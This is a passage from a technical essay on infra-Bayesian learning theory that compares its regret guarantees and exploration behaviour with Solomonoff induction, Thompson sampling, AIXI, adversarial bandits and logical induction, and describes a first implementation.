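The infra-Bayesian agent can have a law that describes part of the sequence. The law requires a 0 on every turn whose number is a multiple of 4 or 9, and lets Murphy choose the rest. Multiples of 4 make up 1/4 of all turns and multiples of 9 make up 1/9, but 1/36 of turns are multiples of both, so the law fixes 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/3 of the turns and Murphy chooses the other 2/3.

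If Murphy shows a 1 on every free turn, the pattern breaks on turn 25, the agent switches to X, and its loss is about 6.67 per turn. If Murphy follows the square-free sequence, the agent sees fewer 1s but keeps playing Y, and it loses 7.08 per turn. Misleading the agent now increases its loss, so the foolish policy has a regret of about 0.41 under this law. An agent that learns a class containing the law can't fail this way, even though the law leaves two thirds of the sequence unspecified.

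The bound on an agent's loss under any true law explains why this law is enough and a looser one might not be. Write L*(μ) for the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve in the true environment μ. If μ obeys Λ, then

E(π, μ) − L*(μ) ≤ [V(Λ) − L*(μ)] + Reg(π, Λ).

The left side is the loss that the agent could have avoided by knowing the environment. The term in brackets is the law's slack, the gap between what the law guarantees and what is achievable. Low regret under Λ rules out avoidable losses larger than the slack, but it may allow smaller ones. In the alternating environment, the only true infra-bandit has a slack of 10 − 5 = 5, so a policy can needlessly lose 1 per turn without violating any bound.

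The next table lists the slack of several true laws for the square-free sequence. Each law is periodic, so it needs only finitely many states.

| The law requires a 0 on multiples of | Share of turns left free | Slack per turn | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 3.92 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 4 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.667 | 0.59 | 36 |
| 4, 9 and 25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 900 |
| 4, 9, 25 and 49 | 0.627 | 0.19 | 44,100 |

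Fixing only the multiples of 4 would not be enough, because Murphy could then do more damage by showing 1s than by misleading the agent. If the loss from Y were only 0.5 greater than the loss from X, the law for multiples of 4 and 9 would no longer rule out the failure, so the agent would need the law with a cycle of 900 turns. A law therefore has to be both true and tight enough to be useful, and tighter laws can be far more complicated.

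### False promises in Morse code

The policies so far have low regret, but none of them is the best policy for a particular prior. Optimality helps a classical agent in one special case, where its actions do not affect the observations under any of its hypotheses and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence a positive probability. The Bayes-optimal policy then never plays Y, because playing X instead after any history would lower its expected loss.

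This argument does not apply if some hypotheses allow Y to affect the observations. Matolcsi describes an agent that has found no connection between its actions and the observations, and then notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code. The message promises 1,000 turns of 0s if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000. The agent obeys, but the 0s don't come. A new message apologises for the lie and promises 10,000 turns of 0s for playing Y until turn 10,000, and so on.

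Whether the agent keeps obeying depends on its prior. For each n, the prior could include a hypothesis in which messages appear until turn 10ⁿ and obedience then brings the reward. If messages are very unlikely under all the other hypotheses, seeing them makes some hypothesis of this kind probable. If the agent obeys and the promised reward doesn't come at turn 10ⁿ, that rules out the hypothesis for n but not the one for n + 1, which also predicted the earlier messages.

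The agent eventually stops because of discounting. On turn t, playing Y costs 1 now, and the promised 0s, each worth 10, are about 9t turns away. If the agent gives the promise a probability of one half, it obeys as long as

½ · 10 · γ^(9t) > 1, or t < (ln 5)/(9(1 − γ)) approximately.

This is about 0.18 of the agent's effective lifespan. Playing Y for that long adds about 0.16 to its total loss, and this added loss doesn't shrink as γ approaches one. The hypothesis class contains no traps, because each promise concerns a fixed number of turns. The class is learnable, but the real environment isn't in it, so the learnability theorem gives no guarantee for that environment.

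An infra-Bayes-optimal agent can fall for the same messages. This can happen when its prior favours laws that require Murphy both to send the messages and to keep the promise, and includes no law that requires the messages alone. Under a law that doesn't constrain Murphy, the worst case is a 1 on every turn, which loses 10 per turn. If half the bits in the messages are 1s, an agent that reads and obeys them loses only 6 per turn, so obeying doesn't make the worst case worse. Obeying helps under the laws with a promise, so the agent obeys.

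A tighter law would protect the agent. For example, a law that allows 1s on at most 55 of every 100 turns, whatever the agent does, guarantees an average loss of at most 5.5 per turn. That is less than 6, so an agent that learns this law can't go on obeying. Matolcsi considered a collection of such limits as a general remedy, but a sequence with longer and longer runs of 0s and 1s would break all of them, because some run of 1s would eventually fill a window of any length.

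### Solomonoff induction and selected bits

An agent with a less contrived prior might not be fooled. The hypothesis that obeying a message brings the reward is about as simple as the hypothesis that disobeying it does, so a prior based on simplicity would give the two similar weight. Matolcsi suspects that such a prior would protect both the infra-Bayesian agent and the classical one, in which case the example gives no reason to prefer laws.

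Solomonoff induction is the classical predictor with a simplicity prior. It considers all programs and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Write M(h) for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the bits h. Some programs print h and then nothing more, so M(h0) + M(h1) is less than M(h). The normalised version of the predictor ignores the missing weight and gives the next bit b a probability of

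M(hb) / (M(h0) + M(h1)).

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that this version learns every exact computable pattern. Let f be a program that reads any history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often and is never wrong, the normalised probability of the correct bit tends to one on the turns when f predicts. The other bits can be arbitrary, even uncomputable. The theorem covers the rule that every second bit is 0. It also covers image recognition, where a simple rule may connect each label to its picture even though nothing simple generates the pictures.

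The proof concerns programs that reproduce the history and then print the wrong bit on a turn when f predicts. Running f on their output shows where the first mistake occurs, so one can cut the output there, and each program then describes a single finite string. Such programs have negligible weight compared with programs that can go on printing, so the probability of the wrong bit tends to zero.

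Normalising is essential. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, but the unnormalised probability of the repeated bit doesn't converge to one, because programs that have stopped printing hold too much of the weight at infinitely many of these positions.

The claim about negligible weight relied on an unpublished proof by other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version, but in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* they bounded the errors by a different method. If a k-bit program can decide whether a string fits the pattern, the squared errors on the predictable bits add up to at most order k⁴ · 4ᵏ. The sum is finite, so the errors tend to zero, and the 2011 theorem follows without the unpublished proof.

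Convergence may still be slow. Each extra bit in the program more than quadruples the bound, whereas for a fully computable sequence, the sum of the unsquared errors is proportional to k. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for patterns in general. They proved one, of order k³ log⁴ k, for labels that a program can compute from the preceding input within a fixed time limit. They also found patterns for which the sum of the unsquared errors has no finite bound.

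### The noisy case

The 2011 theorem applies only to patterns without exceptions. It does not cover a sequence in which each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8, independently of everything else, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues left open the general form of the question of whether the predictor's probability of a 0 on the even bits converges to 0.8. Matolcsi guessed that the answer was yes but would be hard to prove.

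*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proved this result for a modified predictor that uses a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. With such an oracle, the predictor's hypotheses can include its own forecasts.

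The proof uses this property. Suppose a law gives an interval for the probability of the next bit after every history. For the noisy rule, the interval is the single point 0.8 on even turns and everything from 0 to 1 on odd turns. Now take a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast but moves it to the nearest end of the interval whenever it falls outside. If the true environment obeys the law, this corrected forecast does better on average each time the predictor is outside the interval. But the predictor already gives the corrected hypothesis some weight, which limits how far it can fall behind. If dₜ is the distance from the forecast to the interval on turn t, then

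E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C)(ln 2)/2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the intervals and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the interval on at most about 3,500 turns on average. This holds in every environment that obeys the law, so a single predictor learns all the computable laws of this kind, much like the forecaster in Kosoy's 2017 paper.

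Kusum notes that the result doesn't settle the question for ordinary Solomonoff induction. Ordinary programs can approach its forecasts but can't compute how close they are, so the corrected forecast need not be one of its hypotheses. The proofs by Bauwens and Kuznetsov cover only exact patterns, so the noisy case remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a separate theorem for either case. The noisy rule is a law with a few states, and the guarantee for it follows from learning any class that contains it. This guarantee also covers actions, unlike the results on prediction. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that chose its actions with a Solomonoff prior would learn to play X in the earlier examples. One would first have to remove the hypotheses with traps, and even then the prospect of a large future reward might mislead the agent where a predictor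 would be safe.

### Can a rich class be tractable?

For an infra-Bayesian agent to behave sensibly in the real world, its hypothesis class must contain a true and sufficiently tight law for nearly every environment the agent is likely to meet, yet be small enough for a machine to learn. Matolcsi doubts that a class can do both. He thinks the laws would probably have to be so detailed that the agent couldn't handle them, which would bring back the problem laws were meant to solve. He calls the current guarantees "pretty weak", though he finds it plausible that the theory is a step towards better ones.

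Kosoy is more optimistic, arguing that an agent with limited computing power and a simplicity prior over complete descriptions has to believe, falsely, that the universe is easy to compute. A simplicity prior over laws needs only the weaker assumption that the universe obeys some laws that are simple and easy to compute. For instance, a person can't compute what every cell in their body will do, but a law can still put an upper bound on the probability that they will have a stroke in the next few seconds.

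This explains why a manageable class could contain true laws, but it doesn't show that those laws would be tight. Every environment satisfies the law that allows everything, and no law is simpler or takes less computation. The square-free sequence has a simple definition, yet a finite-state law needs a cycle of 44,100 turns to reduce the slack to 0.19.

The success of deep learning is more direct evidence about tightness. Neural networks learn to predict text, images and much else with a feasible amount of data and computation. Kosoy takes this as a sign that rich and tractable priors exist, even if nobody can yet write one down. Such a prior probably can't cover everything, because if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient learner can predict every sequence that an efficient program can produce. The regularities that networks learn must be more tractable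 than that. In the early 2020s, Kosoy thought a good theory of deep learning would more likely than not appear within a decade. Without one, the evidence supports the existence of a suitable class but doesn't supply the regret bound, and a network that predicts well on familiar data can still fail on unfamiliar data.

Kosoy's other proposal, Turing reinforcement learning, gives the agent a computer as part of its environment. The agent can run programs on it and observe the results, which its laws can relate to the rest of the world. A finite-state law can't generate the square-free numbers, but it can require each observation to match the output of a program that does. The agent then only needs to learn that the match holds, and the computer does the arithmetic. This would reduce the slack to zero without a cycle of 44,100 turns. However, the agent would also have to find the right program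 among all those it could run, and doing so efficiently would again depend on the prior.

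## How exploration arises, compared with other learning theories

An agent that always takes the action it currently considers best may never discover a better one. Many learning algorithms therefore include an explicit rule for exploring, such as trying a random action from time to time. Infra-Bayesian theory has no such rule, but it requires the agent's regret to vanish on every law in its class. An agent can only achieve this by testing every law under which a test would be worthwhile.

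### Exploration without a rule

In the earlier example with arms A and B, A's loss probability can reach 0.4 under both laws, while B's can reach 0.6 under the broad law but only 0.2 under the narrow one. Under the narrow law, an agent that never plays B has a regret of 0.2 whatever γ is, so an agent that learns both laws has to try B. If the class contained only the broad law, always playing A would have no regret, and the agent would have no reason to try B.

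Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the agent's prior and its lifespan. Suppose an infra-Bayes-optimal agent gives the narrow law a probability of 0.01. Discovering that B is good can then lower the prior-weighted average of its worst-case losses by at most 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Under the broad law, Murphy can make the loss from each play of B 0.2 higher than the loss from a play of A, so a hundred tests add about 20(1 − γ) to the total loss. The tests can be worthwhile only if the effective lifespan exceeds about 10,000 turns.

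An agent that lives long enough will run such tests without any instruction to explore. The proof that infra-bandits are learnable uses a fixed schedule of test turns only because that is a convenient way to construct one policy with low regret.

### Optimism about the law, pessimism within it

Kosoy's IUCB algorithm has no exploration schedule. It explores because it is optimistic about which law is true, although it plans for the worst case within that law. In the comments on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy describes a similar pattern as the natural way to satisfy an infra-Bayesian regret bound. Every so often, the agent chooses a hypothesis that seems plausible given its observations and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy.

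The next table shows why the agent should be optimistic about one thing and pessimistic about the other. It gives the worst-case loss per turn for arms A and B as γ approaches one.

| About which law is true | Within the law | What the agent plays | Broad law | Narrow law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | B until its losses rule out the narrow law, then A | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Always A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
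| Optimistic | Optimistic | Always B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent that is pessimistic about the law assumes the broad one. No observation can contradict this assumption, because every environment that obeys the narrow law also obeys the broad one. So the agent never tries B or finds out that B is good.

An agent that is optimistic within the law has the opposite problem. B's best-case loss is 0.1 and A's is 0.2, so the agent plays B even after it has ruled out the narrow law. If B then causes losses 60% of the time, this doesn't contradict the broad law, so the agent has no reason to switch to A.

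As long as B's average loss stays at or below 0.2, the agent does as well as the narrow law guarantees, even if that law is false. If the average rises clearly above 0.2, the agent corrects its optimism by discarding the narrow law and switching to A.

### Other approaches to exploration

The table below compares the infra-Bayesian approach with six others. Thompson sampling and AIXI are Bayesian, and logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements.

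| Approach | What it assumes about the world | What makes the agent explore | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian regret | It obeys some law in a learnable class | Regret would otherwise stay high on some law | Low regret permits bad choices when events go better than the laws guarantee |
| Scheduled random exploration | No test does lasting harm | A fixed rule | The agent eventually tries even disastrous actions |
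| Optimism | It fits one of the hypotheses, and mistakes are reversible | Uncertain options look attractive | The agent walks into traps |
| Thompson sampling | It is one of the hypotheses, and recovery becomes cheap | The agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random | The agent ignores the cost of exploring |
| AIXI | It is computable | Only the expected value of information | A bad prior can stop exploration |
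| Adversarial bandit algorithms | Losses may follow any pattern, but the agent has private randomness | The agent draws its actions at random | The agent ignores how its actions affect later losses |
| Decision theory with logical induction | It gives the agent evidence about the actions it takes | A forced step, in the usual version | An environment that detects exploration can punish it |

### Schedules and optimism

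Random exploration is the simplest approach. Abram Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, objects that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If pressing the button is one of ten actions and the agent picks among them at random on each exploration turn, it has a 99.997% chance of pressing the button within 100 such turns. Random exploration is also poor at finding rewards that require a plan. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random sequence finds it about once in a million attempts.

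Optimistic algorithms try options that could still turn out to be the best. The agent learns from an option that does worse than expected, and otherwise incurs no regret. This reasoning fails when the agent can't recover from a bad result.

An optimistic agent can fail badly when it has to choose between left and right in environments E and F, where the wrong direction causes a loss on every later turn. Even if it could learn the correct direction by spending ten turns reading a sign, it doesn't, because it assumes that one of the environments is the true one and goes straight in the direction that is correct there. If the other environment is the true one, its regret is 1, whatever γ is. A Bayes-optimal agent with a long enough lifetime reads the sign, because it compares policies across both environments.

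### A recent result for discounted processes

For ordinary MDPs with finitely many states, classical theory now has nearly optimal rates. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, present a Bayesian algorithm that measures how uncertain its model is about each action in each state. It converts this uncertainty u into a weight P between 0 and 1, and plans as if the reward were

(1 − P) · r + P · u,

where r is the estimated reward. Many optimistic algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to r, even when r is itself unreliable. In Ma and Lee's formula, an unreliable estimate counts for less, and the agent relies on it more as it gathers data.

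With n states and k actions, they prove that total regret over N turns is, with high probability, at most of order

√(nkN)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + n²k/(1 − γ)²,

apart from logarithms. No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than a logarithmic factor, and the first term dominates once N exceeds n³k/(1 − γ). With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.99, that takes 400,000 turns. They also bound the number of turns on which the agent's policy is more than a given amount worse than optimal. They believe theirs is the first algorithm to come this close to the lower bound on that number without access to a simulator.

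These bounds use a different definition of regret from the infra-Bayesian one. On each turn, Ma and Lee take the best expected future reward from the state the agent has reached and subtract the expected future reward of its current policy, then add up these differences over all turns. An agent that has gone the wrong way in E or F has zero regret on every later turn, since no policy could do better from there. The bounds therefore hold for processes with traps, but they don't guarantee that the agent avoids them.

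The bound also becomes useful only after many turns. After 400,000 turns (4,000 effective lifespans of 100 turns each at γ = 0.99), each of its two terms still allows an average regret of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Infra-Bayesian regret counts every turn from the first and places nearly all of its weight on the first few effective lifespans.

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) argue in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* for a measure of regret that excludes the effects of past mistakes. Their example is much like the choice between E and F. After a wrong first move, undiscounted regret grows in proportion to the number of turns, even though the agent knows the truth after one observation. They divide regret into the loss so far, the unavoidable consequences of the agent's current state, and the loss from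 acting badly from now on. They keep only the last part, which they call residual regret, and prove that under certain conditions its expected value falls exponentially for Thompson sampling. Residual regret is a sensible measure of whether an agent has learned, but it doesn't measure whether the agent avoided a trap.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by drawing one environment at random from the agent's posterior distribution and following that environment's optimal policy for a while. The agent then updates its beliefs and draws again. As long as no observation contradicts a hypothesis in which some untried action is excellent, the agent may draw that hypothesis and try the action.

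Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study this method for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The environments may have hidden states and unlimited memory. The agent follows each sampled policy long enough to cover most of the discounted future. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best achievable future reward tends to zero over time.

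The proof that average regret also vanishes requires the environment to be recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until turn t, another follows the optimal policy until then, and both act optimally from turn t. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future rewards tends to zero as t grows, where the weights on future rewards are normalised to add up to one.

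This condition is hard to satisfy with a fixed discount rate. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 per turn, except that recovering from a mistake takes ten turns without reward. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 9.6% of its discounted future reward no matter when it makes the mistake. Because this loss doesn't shrink over time, the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues also consider discounting that makes the agent more patient as it ages. If turn t has a weight proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, the loss is about 4.9% at turn 10,000 and 0.5% at turn 1,000,000. Infra-Bayesian theory instead reduces the loss by comparing agents whose fixed discount rates approach one.

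Thompson sampling doesn't weigh the losses from exploring against the likely benefit. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one good arm and many gambles. Suppose the first arm always causes a loss of 0.005. Of a hundred others, one causes no loss and the rest cause a loss of 1, and the agent considers each of the hundred equally likely to be the best. If it draws a new hypothesis on every turn, it tries those arms one by one, and its expected normalized discounted loss is about 0.37 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.005 for always playing the first arm. Thompson sampling searches this way even when the agent's effective lifespan is shorter than the roughly 10,000 turns needed to make the search worthwhile.

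Traps make this worse. Leike and colleagues note that to become optimal in the long run in every environment, an agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains a large reward. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so any of them counts as optimal.

### Why AIXI can fail to explore

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. It explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this is false for some priors.

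The best-known counterexample is the "dogmatic prior" from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The construction starts with any computable policy π, however foolish. For each environment, it adds a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. It then shifts nearly all the prior probability from the originals to the copies.

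Suppose π earns 0.02 per turn, while deviating would earn 1 per turn. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.01 to this true hypothesis and 0.99 to eternal punishment for deviating. Deviating then has an expected value of 0.01, less than π's 0.02, so the agent follows π. Both hypotheses predict the same observations under π, so their probabilities never change. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agent relies on its prior at the start because it knows little, and that too little exploration then preserves the prior's bias.

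This doesn't contradict the theorem that Bayes-optimal agents learn every learnable countable class, because the class of all computable environments isn't learnable. It contains E and F without the sign, along with many other traps. Despite its name, the dogmatic prior does meet the theorem's condition of being non-dogmatic, since it gives every computable environment a positive probability.

If the punishment in the example lasted only 1,000 turns, the agent would risk it once its effective lifespan exceeded about 1,500 turns. The low prior probability of the truth would then only delay exploration.

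The two results also concern different limits. Critics of AIXI fix the discount rate and ask whether the agent eventually acts optimally, while learnability is about how regret changes as agents' lifespans grow. In the bandit with the hundred gambles, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 plays the first arm forever, so it fails the critics' test even though the class has no traps. But its regret is only 0.005, and a Bayes-optimal agent with a longer lifespan would search for the best arm.

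### Adversarial bandit algorithms

Algorithms such as Exp3 need neither a prior nor a true hypothesis. They explore because they draw every action at random and never reduce an arm's probability to zero. Their benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight, with the sequence of losses held fixed, so it leaves out any effect the agent's actions have on later losses.

For example, suppose playing arm A adds 0.1 more loss than arm B on the current turn but reduces the loss on the next turn by 0.5, whichever arm the agent plays then. The agent might lose 0.4 per turn by always playing A and 0.8 by always playing B. On every turn, however, B's loss is 0.1 lower than A's, so Exp3 learns to play B and loses about 0.8 per turn, with almost no regret by its own standard. An infra-MDP with two states can describe the delayed effect, and an agent that learns this law will play A.

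### Logical induction and forced exploration

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, it treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. It sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A decision theory can estimate how good each action would be from the prices of bets that apply only if the agent takes that action.

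The market refunds a bet on what an action would lead to if the agent does something else. If the agent wrongly believes an action is terrible, it avoids the action, the bets on it are refunded, and nobody loses money by holding the false belief. The usual remedy is to force the agent to take each action occasionally. A logical version, called the chicken rule, makes an agent take any action that it has proved it won't take. These forced steps provide evidence about actions the agent would otherwise avoid.

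Demski prefers an agent that explores only for the value of the information, and compares this with the infra-Bayesian approach. He would like to prove that such an agent explores everything except actions it considers too risky. The proof would require some assumption about traps. He also considers a stronger result, in which the agent's own belief in traps is the only obstacle to learning.

Even unlimited experiments can't settle some questions about actions not taken. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the small box contains $1 and the big one contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that takes only the big box receives $10. If it believes the contents don't depend on its choice, it concludes that taking both would have earned $11. It can never test this, since it didn't take both. In a market that settles bets on untaken actions using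 the agent's own beliefs, the traders who correctly bet that taking both earns $1 would lose their money.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to settle such bets. A law gives the possible outcomes of each whole policy, and the agent can test a policy by following it. In a reply to Demski, Kosoy mentions that one can also treat an infra-Bayesian hypothesis as a joint belief about actions and observations, in the style of evidential decision theory.

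### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a puzzle for agents that reason logically about their own decisions. An agent can cross a bridge for a reward of 10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a reward of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a contradiction in its logic that triggers the chicken rule. An agent that crosses because it expects a reward of 10 gets it. Yet the agent can apparently prove that it should stay:

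1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must have done so for a bad reason, because its own logic told it not to.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
4. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this conditional about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

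So the agent proves that crossing leads to −10 and refuses to cross, whatever its prior. Demski suggests separating the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed from what it can prove about crossing. The two should agree in real situations, but the estimate could stay at 10 in the hypothetical case where the agent has a proof that crossing is bad. The agent would then cross for a good reason, so step 2 would fail.

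An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't prove things about itself, so Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge when the learner crosses as an exploration step. A learner that initially believes crossing is good crosses on ordinary turns and keeps getting rewards. One that initially believes crossing is bad crosses only to explore, and the explosions confirm its belief. Demski finds this second outcome unfortunate but less troubling than the original puzzle, where no prior helps.

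The outcome also depends on how long each test lasts. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent has crossed on fewer than half of the previous 100 turns. An agent that tests crossing on isolated turns gets −10 every time. An agent that tests a hypothesis by following its optimal policy for long enough gets −10 fifty times and then 10 on every turn after that.

Demski said that infra-Bayesian agents don't "respect logic", meaning that they don't give probability one to statements with sufficiently short proofs. Kosoy asked for a concrete situation in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski didn't have one and didn't claim that such agents would fail. He thought it plausible that they would handle Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that perform badly, but that this would give researchers no insight into the correct reasoning. Kosoy suggested studying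 the puzzle with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

### What else separates the two theories

Demski also asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent could oscillate between hypotheses, as a Bayesian can when none of its hypotheses is true. Low regret allows oscillation but limits how much loss it can cause. If arms A and B both cause losses 40% of the time, an agent that plays the arm with the lower average loss so far may switch between them forever, but on average it loses no more than it would by always playing A.

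He also pointed out that a logical inductor learns every partial model that applies, while an infra-Bayesian agent may learn only the most useful one. Likewise, in the game with the bits, the agent could have low regret on two separate laws without combining them. The difference comes from the agent's goal of acting well, since Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, which only makes predictions, also learns every true incomplete model. Demski lists as an open question what a logical inductor's broader knowledge guarantees about decisions.

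Demski wrote that the conditions for infra-Bayesian learnability were still wide open. Kosoy agreed that they needed more work but replied that the absence of traps is roughly sufficient, as in finite classes of episodic laws.

They disagree more deeply about what a theory of rational agents should guarantee. Demski values the market because it lets beliefs change through further thought, without new observations. Kosoy thinks Turing reinforcement learning can do the same by treating the results of computations as new evidence. She also asks why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if no such trade is possible in the agent's environment. In her view, a standard for beliefs should follow from a standard for decisions. Demski concedes this weakness but still finds the market useful because it leads to properties that are attractive for other reasons.

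### The hot stove

Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagreed about exploration. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and that expects Murphy to choose the worst outcome its laws allow. When the rain stops, the agent concludes that Murphy is luring it to the stove. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would never have offered both as bait. The agent has no plan for such good luck and may touch the stove.

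Kosoy objected that an agent touches the stove to explore, testing hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good. People who experimented with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already burned its hand many times. He accepted that every agent must explore, but found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would avoid a known harm.

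Kosoy conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't keep the agent away from the stove, and later gave a small example. Observation p causes no loss and observation q causes a loss of 1. Action a adds no loss and action b, which corresponds to touching the stove, adds 0.1. The law allows any observations. Always taking a is optimal, but so is taking b after every p and a otherwise, because under either policy the worst Murphy can do is show q on every turn. If Murphy showed p to provoke b, the agent would lose only 0.1 on that turn instead of 1.

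If the world shows p on every turn, the second policy takes b on every turn except the first. This can't be exploration, because a learning policy spends a shrinking share of its time on tests. Matolcsi is therefore right about what the guarantee permits, though a practical algorithm may not behave this way. Kosoy expects that an algorithm like IUCB would not touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis made it beneficial, as long as the algorithm chooses sensibly among each hypothesis's optimal policies.

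Kosoy proposed a stricter condition to exclude the foolish policies. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little random noise affects the law, as the noise goes to zero. Suppose the observation is random on 1% of turns, so that p appears on 0.5% of turns even if Murphy never chooses it. Taking b after p is then worse by about 0.0005 per turn on average, with no benefit. Always taking a is better however small the noise is, so it is the only robustly optimal policy. Kosoy suggested requiring a learning algorithm to converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law.

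She soon found a flaw in this proposal. Several laws can be true at once, and in general no single policy is optimal for all of them. She then considered requiring only convergence to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement of each true law, meaning a law that allows less. But in the example, under one refinement, taking b immediately after p must produce another p. Spending 0.1 then avoids a loss of 1, so the foolish policy is robustly optimal and the weaker requirement permits it again.

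A law under which the agent's actions never affect the observations would rule this out. But to express it as a law with states, Kosoy would have to hide some of what happens from Murphy, and she was unsure whether the condition would then be consistent. She guessed that it would be if the agent could use randomness hidden from Murphy, but this would break at least the current way of handling Newcomb's problem.

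She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally. It can never be certain that the stove always does harm, because touching it may have a hidden benefit under some hypothesis the agent hasn't tested. An agent with a perfect model of the world could stop exploring, because it would have no unknown benefits left to discover.

### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

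It is reasonable for an agent to keep exploring if touching a stove hurts for a few minutes, but not if it might kill the agent. Kosoy has suggested that an agent should be optimistic where resolving its uncertainty would do little harm and pessimistic where it would do a lot. Ordinary optimism fails when there are traps because it doesn't account for this difference.

One way to apply the principle is to give each hypothesis a list of the actions that are safe in each state. An action is safe if it doesn't reduce the reward the agent can still obtain in the long run. The agent explores only with actions that all its remaining hypotheses list as safe. What it learns may eliminate some hypotheses, which can make more actions safe to try. In the choice between left and right, reading the sign is safe under both E and F, while each direction is safe under only one of them. The agent therefore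 reads the sign, eliminates one environment and goes in the correct direction. Without the sign, it has no safe action to start with.

Kosoy thinks the same idea could improve learning even where every mistake is reversible. Most known regret bounds depend on how bad a mistake can be, so the possibility of one very bad mistake weakens the guarantee, even if a careful agent would never make it. The principle doesn't produce a Bayes-optimal policy, but she suggests it may approximate one well enough.

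## A first implementation and its tests

For about six years, infra-Bayesian agents existed only in definitions and proofs. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. Their program handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, such as bandits. The paper came out in May 2026 and links to the code on GitHub. The organisers of RLC's *Finding the Frame* (2026), a workshop in Montréal on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning, then accepted it for their August meeting.

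### How the agent stores its beliefs

The agent's belief is an infradistribution, which is an infinite set of a-measures (λμ, b). The worst case over this set occurs at one of its extreme points, just as a linear function over a polygon has its lowest value at a corner. The program therefore stores only the extreme points that can be the worst case for some payoff function, and in these problems there are finitely many.

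A hypothesis without Knightian uncertainty is a single a-measure. The program can combine hypotheses by averaging them with prior weights, as a Bayesian would, or by pooling them in one list without weights. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.7 under another. Averaging the two hypotheses with equal weights gives one a-measure, under which the expected reward is 0.5. Pooling them gives two a-measures, and the worst-case expected reward is 0.3. The two operations can be nested, so an agent can have Knightian uncertainty about which family of hypotheses is true and ordinary probabilities within each family.

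For a bandit, the program summarises the history of each arm with two counts, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. If a measure gives weight cᵢ to a reward probability of pᵢ, it assigns a particular history of that arm the probability

Σ cᵢ pᵢ^R (1 − pᵢ)^(N−R).

The order of the rewards doesn't matter. After 100 pulls of one arm, R has 101 possible values, compared with about 10³⁰ possible reward sequences.

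On each turn, the agent does the following:

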